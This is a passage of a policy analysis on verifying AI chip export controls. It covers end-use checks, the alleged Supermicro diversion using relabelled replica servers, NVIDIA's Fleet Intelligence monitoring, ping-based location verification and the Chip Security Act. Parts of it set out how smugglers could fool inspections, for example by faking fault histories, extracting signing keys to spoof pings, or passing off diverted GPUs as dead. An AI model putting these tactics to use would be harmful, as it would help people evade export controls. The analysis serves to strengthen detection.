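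The license exception for servicing and replacement parts (RPL) doesn't mention AI chips. Section 740.2 limits the use of license exceptions for particular goods. For example, it allows RPL for one-for-one replacement of certain bearings with missile uses. When the Bureau of Industry and Security first controlled advanced AI chips in October 2022, it barred most license exceptions for shipping them to restricted destinations but still allowed RPL. In principle, a supplier could therefore replace a lawfully exported A100 in China without a new license, unless the original license prohibited it. The H100s in Shenzhen's repair shops almost certainly don't qualify, because they were probably never lawfully exported.

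The duty to destroy or return the old part applies only when the exporter relies on license exception RPL, which it doesn't need if the export requires no license. Until November 2026, in practice, AI chips could be exported without a license to much of the world, including Singapore and Malaysia. An owner there could get a replacement module and keep, sell or repair the old one without breaking this rule.

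### What an exporter has to prove

For a GPU module, RPL requires the exporter to ensure that the old part is destroyed or returned, but doesn't require a certificate. It does require a certificate for explosives detectors, concealed-object scanners, and many military items. Exporters of those goods must keep records of what they replaced, the type of repair, where the item was, who received it, and how many they shipped, along with a "certification of the destruction or return".

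Even this longer record has no line for a serial number. But under RPL, someone who brings a firearm into the United States for repair must give customs officers a list that includes the make, model, caliber and serial number. BIS could combine the two requirements for accelerators, which would produce something close to the shared entry for each return that a chip registry needs.

Exporters generally must keep export records for five years. That may be too short for AI chips. An exporter could now lawfully throw away the paperwork for an A100 supposedly destroyed in 2020, although working A100s still sold for thousands of dollars each in 2026.

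BIS also has limited means of counting these replacements. Exporters state in their filings which exception they used, so BIS could list the RPL shipments that left the United States. But much of NVIDIA's hardware ships from Asia, and those shipments may never appear in a US filing.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It adds a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. Avellar and Grunewald suggested starting their embassy inspections in three of the five countries: Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

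For other owners in those five countries, a replacement module now needs a license or an exception. If they use the RPL exception, they must also destroy or return the old module. The new rule wasn't written for failed chips, but it might extend this duty to some of the places where smugglers have been most active.

The rule amends ten parts of the regulations, including Part 740, which contains License Exception RPL, Part 743 on reporting and Part 762 on record-keeping, so exporters can't assume that the August conditions still apply unchanged. The best-known changes to license exceptions don't concern RPL. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, BIS removed several exceptions that came with a January 2025 rule it never enforced, and kept one for chip manufacturing. BIS is taking comments until 19 January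 2027, so anyone who wants a clear rule on failed accelerators can ask for one.

The reporting duty doesn't appear to cover disposal. Morrison Foerster describes it as falling on the exporter, reexporter or transferor, meaning the companies that ship chips or hand them over. On that reading, a module that fails and stays in the building wouldn't trigger a report, because nobody ships it or hands it over. A useful disposal report would have to come from the data center's operator.

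An operator in Malaysia might need a license to hand failed GPUs to a local recycler, because export law treats a change of end user within one country as a transfer, and the new license requirement covers transfers. A GPU that a workshop could repair probably still counts as a controlled chip, while a crushed one presumably doesn't. If BIS reads the rule this way, the license application would record who received the failed modules. Operators would also have a reason to break the dies before the recycler arrives.

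Another part of the rule could give some operators a motive to invent failures. It now requires a license for chips going to a data center anywhere in the world that provides large amounts of computing to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. An operator that gave a Chinese customer access to 800 could claim that 50 had died to bring the total below the limit on paper. The control also covers later changes of use and applies to whoever has the chips at the time, so buying them second-hand wouldn't exempt an operator.

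### How an end-use check works

An end-use check is a government visit or inquiry to confirm that an exported item is where, and with whom, the exporter said. BIS does some before shipment, to see whether the buyer is genuine. Most are post-shipment verifications, made after delivery. Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes the process:

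1. **Selection.** A specialist in the United States searches shipping and license records and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers or destinations, and proposes a check for approval.
2. **Notice.** The specialist asks the exporter for its shipping documents and tells the foreign government, the buyer or both about the visit.
3. **Consent.** The officer assigned to the check arranges a date through the US embassy and the host government. In China, the commerce ministry has to agree before a visit can happen.
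4. **Visit.** The officer goes to the item's final destination, looks for it, asks how the buyer uses it and collects evidence such as photographs.
5. **Rating.** The officer recommends a result, the specialist records it, and a supervisor decides.
6. **Follow-up.** After a bad result, the specialist adds the companies to a watch list for closer screening and may open an investigation.

The officer compares the goods with the documents from the original sale. Specialists try to obtain the export license and its conditions, the export filing, a bill of lading or airway bill, a purchase order or invoice, and a description or pictures of the product. None of these documents records what happened after delivery. If an invoice lists 100 servers by chassis number, an officer could match every server without learning anything about the 800 GPU modules inside.

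End-use checks are harder for older shipments. Two specialists told the auditors how far back they looked for shipments to check. One looked at the previous 12 months, and the other went back as far as five years. After five years, some of the original modules would be gone for ordinary reasons, and an officer who asked to see every module would need a way to account for the missing ones.

The three possible results of an end-use check are favorable, unfavorable and unverified. A check is favorable if the buyer is using the item as the license and regulations allow, and unfavorable if there are signs of a violation, such as diversion. It is unverified if the officer can't complete it, for example because the buyer won't cooperate or nobody can establish what became of the item.

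If an owner says a chip failed or was destroyed but has no good evidence, the case fits the unverified category, because the officer has found no violation but can't say where the chip went. This is a sensible default, similar to keeping an unexplained chip in its owner's ledger. It could be harsh on an honest owner, though, because the follow-up may be the same as for a buyer who refuses to let the officer in. Of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified.

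### How many checks BIS can make

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. That was up from more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries the year before, according to a bill on congress.wiki.

Export control officers posted at US embassies and consulates made about 88% of the 2025 checks. BIS had only 11 such officers abroad that year, according to congress.wiki's summary of a related bill that would raise the number to at least 20. The 11 officers made about 1,620 checks, or roughly three a week each, including travel and reports, which leaves little time to take servers apart. Congress has since provided money to hire more officers, and BIS says it is greatly expanding its enforcement staff in 2026.

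BIS as a whole has grown more slowly than its workload might suggest. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024. A separate GAO review of firearms exports found that staff from the government's trade promotion agency carried out some end-use checks, and that BIS had no guidance for handling their potentially conflicting duties. The conflict would matter for AI servers too, because the person inspecting a buyer might also be helping US companies sell to it. Inspectors without technical training might also struggle to tell a real GPU module from a good copy.

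The 1,786 post-shipment checks cover every kind of controlled product. If owners abroad had 1 million accelerators under US controls and replaced 0.45% of them each year, the replacement rate from Illinois, they would report 4,500 failures, about two and a half times the number of checks BIS made. One visit could cover many chips at a large data center, and an inspector would need to see only a sample. But at the present scale, BIS would have to give up much of its other work or hire people to check failed chips.

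Coverage looks far worse for China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment verifications for exports to China and Hong Kong over fiscal years 2020 to 2024, out of more than 9.3 million exports, or about one in 14,600. In its reply to the Russia audit, BIS objected to such comparisons because most US exports, such as farm products, aren't under its control or pose little risk. The objection is fair, and BIS could be checking a much higher share of AI chip shipments.

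BIS had less excuse for how it handled checks after selecting them. The auditors found 99 of the 642 checks still open in BIS's case system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. For most of the other 76, the visit had taken place, but specialists hadn't submitted the results on time. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. For 13 checks with bad results, the Chinese companies were missing from the watch list. BIS managers didn't know about the overdue checks until the auditors told them, partly because the case system can't send reminders.

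Completed checks were also poorly documented. In the Russia audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in the system. Specialists later produced more documents for 79 of them but found nothing for seven, not even the report of the visit. Supervisors had sometimes decided ratings without seeing the photographs or shipping papers. If a chip registry relied on such a check, nobody could review the result later, or repeat the visit if the chip no longer existed.

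### The Supermicro case

The best-documented attempt to deceive an end-use check involves AI servers. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) with conspiring to divert its servers to China. The account below consists of allegations from the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

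Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, allegedly directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker, worked with them. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. A shipping firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, but they haven't said that all $2.5 billion worth went to China.

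Supermicro's compliance staff wanted to see the servers. The defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer claimed to be storing the real ones. Photographs show some of these "dummy" servers in a rented warehouse in connection with a Supermicro audit in August 2025.

Some of the same replicas were then allegedly used again for a Commerce Department check. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment dates that check to December 2025. Beforehand, Sun and another broker unboxed replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers, and put the replicas back in Supermicro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded this. The Justice Department describes it as an attempt to pass the inspection and doesn't report the result.

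Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, Reuters, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and his trial is now due in March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Prosecutors listed Chang as a fugitive in March 2026.

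### Why labels aren't enough

If the allegations are true, the people involved expected the inspectors to look at boxes, cases and serial numbers. A replica server with the right label would pass that inspection. Warm air softens the adhesive, so someone can move a label from a real server to a replica without tearing it, and the genuine serial number on it will match the invoice.

An inspector could detect replica servers by switching on a few machines, because a replica can't run nvidia-smi, much less sign an attestation report. Testing one server is enough if every server in the warehouse is a replica, but if only a tenth are, the inspector has to test 29 picked at random for a 95% chance of finding one. An eight-GPU server can draw about 10 kilowatts at full load and needs strong cooling, which a storage warehouse may not have, so the inspector might have to take the chosen servers to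 a nearby data center and watch them on the way.

An inspector could start more cheaply by opening the case, lifting out a module and looking at the package under the heat sink. The inspector could also ask a buyer why expensive servers have stayed boxed for months, since they lose money every day they sit idle.

A power test can't expose a fake server that the owner reports as failed. The people staging the warehouse had to pass off non-working objects as idle but working servers. An owner reporting a failure only has to show the inspector something that doesn't switch on, and a replica is enough for that. The inspector would have to examine the hardware to discover that there was no GPU inside. If the owner used real broken modules instead, opening the case would reveal genuine NVIDIA hardware.

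It would be unfair to count this as a failure of end-use checks, which BIS designed to find buyers who don't exist, goods that have disappeared and machines in the wrong hands. A short visit with an invoice can do this reasonably well, and almost 20% of the Russia-related checks produced a result other than favorable. Visits also force smugglers to take risks. Sun and the other broker had to prepare the replicas, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

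### What an inspector would need to confirm a death

The table compares a normal post-shipment check with one that could confirm a particular accelerator is permanently inoperable. The middle column is based on the inspector general's description of the documents and visits, and the last column uses the evidence a full chain of custody would supply.

| What the inspector must settle | Normal evidence | Evidence needed for a claimed death |
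|---|---|---|
| Which chip it is | Sale papers, label | Module serial number and die identifier, read before the failure |
| Whether it failed | Owner's explanation | Fault logs from the time, and a test in a known-good server |
| Where it is now | Visit to the buyer | The module itself, or the vendor's confirmation that it arrived |
| Whether it could run again | Not part of the check | Examination of the die, or destruction in front of a witness |

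The module identifiers should come from NVIDIA or the server maker, because a list from the owner could already include substituted modules. BIS could require exporters to file module serial numbers when they ship a server and to add each replacement later. An officer could then bring the list to an end-use check and ask about any modules that had changed. A remote location check can't replace this list, because it works only if the chip responds.

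The officer would also need the right to take a module away, because few officers will be able to assess a cracked die in a server room and embassies don't have X-ray machines for circuit boards. Sending the module to a laboratory in another country would require the owner's agreement or a license condition, and the host government might object. BIS could include such a condition in licenses for large orders, along with a duty to store failed modules until an officer had inspected them or declined to.

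Advance notice of a visit is less of a problem for dead chips than for working ones, provided that the owner reports each failure when it happens. An owner with two weeks' warning can arrange a warehouse to mislead the officer, but it can't easily change a serial number it gave BIS six months earlier. The officer has good reason to be suspicious of a failure first reported after that notice.

BIS would also need a way to record the result. A favorable rating for a shipment of 800 GPUs doesn't show what happened to the six that the owner described as dead. Each of those six should have its own entry, with the evidence attached, marked as confirmed destroyed, confirmed returned or unresolved. If the owner destroyed a module abroad, as RPL allows, and can offer only a certificate, the entry should stay unresolved until the contractor or the vendor provides its own records to support the certificate.

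## Tracking software and the meaning of a silent chip

An export control officer might visit a data center once in several years, but software on the servers can check the working GPUs every day and record when each one stopped responding. If someone other than the owner keeps that record, the owner can't later choose a convenient date for a claimed failure. But the record ends when the chip stops responding, so it can't show where the chip went next.

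### What Fleet Intelligence records

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for data-center GPUs. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to NVIDIA's code repository, the agent collects each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, utilization, memory and XID error codes, plus data on the server's processor, disks and network. It sends these readings to an online portal, where the customer can view one machine or the whole fleet and get alerts when errors appear or a GPU runs too hot.

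An auditor could use much of this as a fault record. It might show that a GPU logged memory errors for three weeks and then stopped reporting while its server kept running.

How reliably the service can tell which GPU produced a reading depends on the chip's generation. On Blackwell and newer GPUs, it can use attestation to confirm which GPU responded. According to NVIDIA's installation notes, Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, run the agent without attestation, so the service relies on the owner's server to identify them. The A100 is older still and isn't listed among the supported generations in Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, although Rahman often found it the best chip for covert training.

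Attestation doesn't prove that the rest of the record is accurate. Temperatures and error counts presumably pass through software on a machine the owner controls, so a determined owner could fake a few weeks of worsening errors before removing a healthy GPU.

The portal's location data has a similar weakness. It groups servers into "compute zones", which are unassigned until the customer fills them in, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. A zone called "Johor" therefore shows only that someone entered that name. The news site Parameter reports that NVIDIA's technology also measures signal delays between the GPUs and NVIDIA's servers, which would be much better evidence of location.

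### How signal delay limits distance

Ping-based location verification estimates where a chip is from the time signals take to travel between it and servers at known locations, called landmarks. A landmark sends a random challenge, the chip signs it with its private key and returns it, and the landmark measures the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance *d* from the landmark has an upper limit:

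**d ≤ c × t / 2**

Here *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 150 kilometers of distance. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometers. It can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 kilometers away. A reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, or about 20 through optical fiber, where light is slower.

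A chip that replies in 25 milliseconds could be in Hainan, or in Singapore on a congested network. More landmarks help, because the chip must lie within the limit set by each one. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates a precision of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers, which is poor compared with GPS but often enough to identify a country. But GPS signals may not reach inside a data center, and the study notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake them.

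An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make the signal arrive early. But the method depends on the key staying inside the chip, and Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access might extract it. A smuggler could then leave a small computer in Singapore to answer for a GPU in China, and the GPU would never appear to go silent.

### NVIDIA's new requirement

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service. On 30 November 2026, shortly before its chief executive was due to testify to Congress about chips reaching China, the company said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialize in renting out GPUs for AI) outside the United States. The service already monitors more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is about 1% of the 10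 million AI chips that Shavit assumed existed worldwide in 2023, and probably a smaller share of today's total.

BIS, the US export control agency, also uses the records in audits, according to *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026). A provider could therefore have to explain a gap in the monitoring to the US government.

NVIDIA described the requirement as a plan, and its usefulness will depend on the details. It needs a start date, a penalty for providers that don't comply, and a rule for older GPUs that can't attest. For GPUs claimed to be dead, the most important details are how long a GPU can stay silent before someone asks about it and what evidence closes the case. An American supplier with customers in Malaysia told Martin it would gladly adopt the tool if this helped those customers get approved for GPUs. Operators who feel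 the same way might also accept a duty to report failures.

### Which methods passed CSET's test

The most thorough public comparison of tracking methods is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They reviewed five types of methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation covers GPS, location estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings.

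They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means that an outsider can check the result, the result is right, the method resists cheating, and the regulator can use it again later. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. In Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Feldgoise explained that all the other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

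CSET was asking where working chips are. The last column below applies the same methods to a dead one.

| Method | Meets all four criteria | Use on a dead chip |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Yes | Works if the module still exists |
| Mail-in inspection | No | Works if the laboratory can identify the module |
| Video inspection | No | Shows a label and visible damage |
| Inventory software | No | Gives the last readings before the failure |
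| GPS or network-based location | No | None after the failure |
| Pings | Yes | None after the failure |

So of the two methods that passed, only physical inspection still works once a chip has died.

Mail-in inspection, such as the embassy scheme from Avellar and Grunewald, is the method that most resembles sending in a failed chip. Its main security weakness is probably what the owner can do before the parcel arrives. An owner could fly a chip back from another country in time for the deadline, or send a replica or a different chip with the right label. Avellar and Grunewald looked for measures that a government could introduce in about a year, which helps explain why they recommend a method that CSET rates as insecure.

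If a chip is dead, it no longer matters much whether the owner flew it in from abroad, because the auditor mainly wants to know that it is the right chip and that it can't run. But substitution becomes easier, because a dead chip can't attest. A registry that accepts dead chips by mail would therefore depend on identifier readings taken before the failure.

Video has a more basic problem, since the owner decides what the camera shows. A live call might show that a module has no package under its heat sink, but an inspector can't read a fused identifier through a camera or easily tell whether the room is in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen.

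### The cost simulation

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to choose between physical inspections and pings, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. He still wants inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up leads.

A rough calculation with other figures shows why pings cost so much less than inspections. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which is under $1 per chip for a million chips. Shavit expects an inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so if the inspector costs $200,000 a year with travel, each check costs up to $200. Inspection costs also grow with the number of chips, while the landmarks cost almost the same for 10,000 chips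 as for a million. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial", which sounds less optimistic than IAPS's figure, but pings could cost many times more than IAPS expects and still be cheaper than inspections.

A result that holds in 10 million scenarios doesn't depend on a single guess about salaries or smuggling rates, but it can still depend on assumptions that all the scenarios share, possibly including how they treat failed chips. Feldgoise's account of the simulation covers costs and detected diversions but doesn't mention false alarms from dead chips, so the result is no evidence that these would be cheap to deal with.

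Checks on silent chips could easily cost more than the pings. A fleet of a million chips would have about 4,500 permanent silences a year at the Illinois replacement rate. If each check took $2,000 of an inspector's time and travel, the total would be $9 million a year, many times the cost of IAPS's whole system. Inspectors who relied on visits alone would also find empty slots left by dead chips and need the owner to explain them, but only at the sites they visited, while pings would flag every dead chip. Including failed chips in the comparison would therefore probably narrow the advantage of pings, though it might not reverse the ranking.

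### When a chip stops responding

IAPS includes chips that have stopped reporting their location among those that regulators should treat as suspicious. But a silent chip may be dead, unplugged, behind a firewall, or on its way to another country, and regulators cannot tell which from a landmark's data.

Most silences will be short and harmless. The Meta job that Salpekar and colleagues describe had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers would have about 29 interruptions a day, compared with little more than one permanent GPU replacement. Many interruptions wouldn't silence a GPU, so 29 is a high estimate of the daily alerts, but a regulator still can't investigate every pause. A grace period before each alert would prevent most of them. The GPU fault that kept a server on the Delta supercomputer down for 23 hours suggests one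 day is too short. A week may be reasonable, though it is also long enough to ship a GPU anywhere in the world.

Once the grace period ends, the neighboring chips provide the most useful clue.

| What the monitor shows | Likely explanations | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU silent, the other seven in its server responding | Dead GPU, or someone removed it | Which of the two happened |
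| All eight GPUs silent, other servers responding | Fault in the server, or someone unplugged it | Whether the server is still in its rack |
| Whole site silent | Power cut, network fault or new firewall rule | Whether anything left the building |
| New GPU in the silent one's position | Replacement | What happened to the old GPU |
| Silent GPU responding from another site | Transfer, or repair and resale | Whether the first owner lied |

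If one GPU in a server stops responding while the other seven still respond, a power cut or a site-wide firewall can't be the cause. Checks between neighboring systems can also make equipment harder to move. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes a proponent of systems that constantly check for one another, so that a smuggler would have to move the whole group. But these checks can't distinguish a GPU that a smuggler took and reported dead from one that really died.

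The last ping shows where the chip was at that moment. A freight plane at 900 kilometers an hour can reach almost any country within a day, so the ping is soon useless for finding the chip. It can still show that an owner's report is false. For example, the owner may report that a GPU died on 3 March when the landmarks have signed replies from it on 5 March, or that it failed in one country when it last responded from another.

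Error counts seem more promising because GPUs often log errors before they fail. Suppose 500 GPUs go silent, 450 because they died and 50 because someone diverted them. Suppose 60% of the dead ones had logged serious errors beforehand, as had 10% of the diverted ones by coincidence. (These percentages are invented, since nobody has published real ones.) Then 270 dead GPUs and five diverted ones had logged serious errors. A silent GPU with such errors is therefore 98% likely to be dead, compared with 90% for silent GPUs in general.

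But the owner can see the same dashboard. Someone planning to divert 50 GPUs could choose 50 that had logged errors but still worked or could be repaired cheaply. The group with a bad error history would then contain 270 dead GPUs and 50 diverted ones, and the chance that any given GPU in it is dead would fall to 84%, below the starting figure. Error counts are good evidence when the owner is honest, but they can mislead an auditor when the owner plans around them. An auditor should therefore also sample some of the failures with convincing error histories.

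Even an honest error history can't show whether the die failed or only its power circuit, so the chip may still be repairable.

Large-scale smuggling would be hard to disguise as chip failures. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At the Illinois replacement rate, a fleet would need 50 million GPUs to lose half that number each year through ordinary failures, which is five times Shavit's figure for the whole world. If owners had to report failures, investigators would notice an excess of that size, but they would still miss a few dozen false reports.

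A regulator could also keep checking whether chips reported dead come back online. Phone networks check a handset's identification number against a list of stolen phones when it tries to connect, and IAPS suggests this as a model for remote checks on hardware. A registry could keep every supposedly dead chip on such a list and raise an alarm if its identity appeared in an attestation or a ping. This would catch repaired chips that reenter the legal market, but not a GPU whose new owner never lets it contact a landmark server.

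CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales. That body would be the obvious place to report a failure, because it would already have the last ping and the current holder's name. CSET also recommends that an independent organization certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Fleet Intelligence does not meet that standard, because NVIDIA hosts the portal and sells GPUs to the monitored companies.

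### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of location checking for exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". Pings or periodic on-site audits would qualify.

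The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. It is harder to argue that tracking is infeasible now that NVIDIA presents its own tool as a way to verify a chip's location and identity. "Untested" is a fairer complaint, because nobody has run pings across millions of chips whose owners had a reason to cheat.

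Trust is a more serious commercial worry. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) notes that China's internet regulator questioned NVIDIA in 2025 about alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chips. NVIDIA's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Supporters reply that the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch, and CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes the clause in *The Chip Security Act*. That answers the legal point, but foreign buyers may still dislike hardware that reports to an American company. For data centers with no internet connection, CAIS Action Fund points to the on-site audits.

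Other critics consider the bill too weak. Rehman, who doesn't claim legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random or unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them.

A ping mechanism also stops working when the chip does. If Commerce chooses pings, its rules will have to state what evidence the owner must supply for a chip that stops responding. Otherwise, an owner could comply by showing responses from the working chips and explaining the others without evidence.

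As of 5 December 2026, Congress was close to passing the bill. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip measures to the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). If the bill passes in December, the Commerce Department could take until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

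Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU. A system would verify the license before the chip could connect. If that worked, reporting a chip dead would cancel its license, and a thief or smuggler couldn't legally or easily run it. This would do more about working chips being reported dead than any amount of monitoring, but it would also come much closer to the kill switch that the Chip Security Act's supporters have promised not to require.
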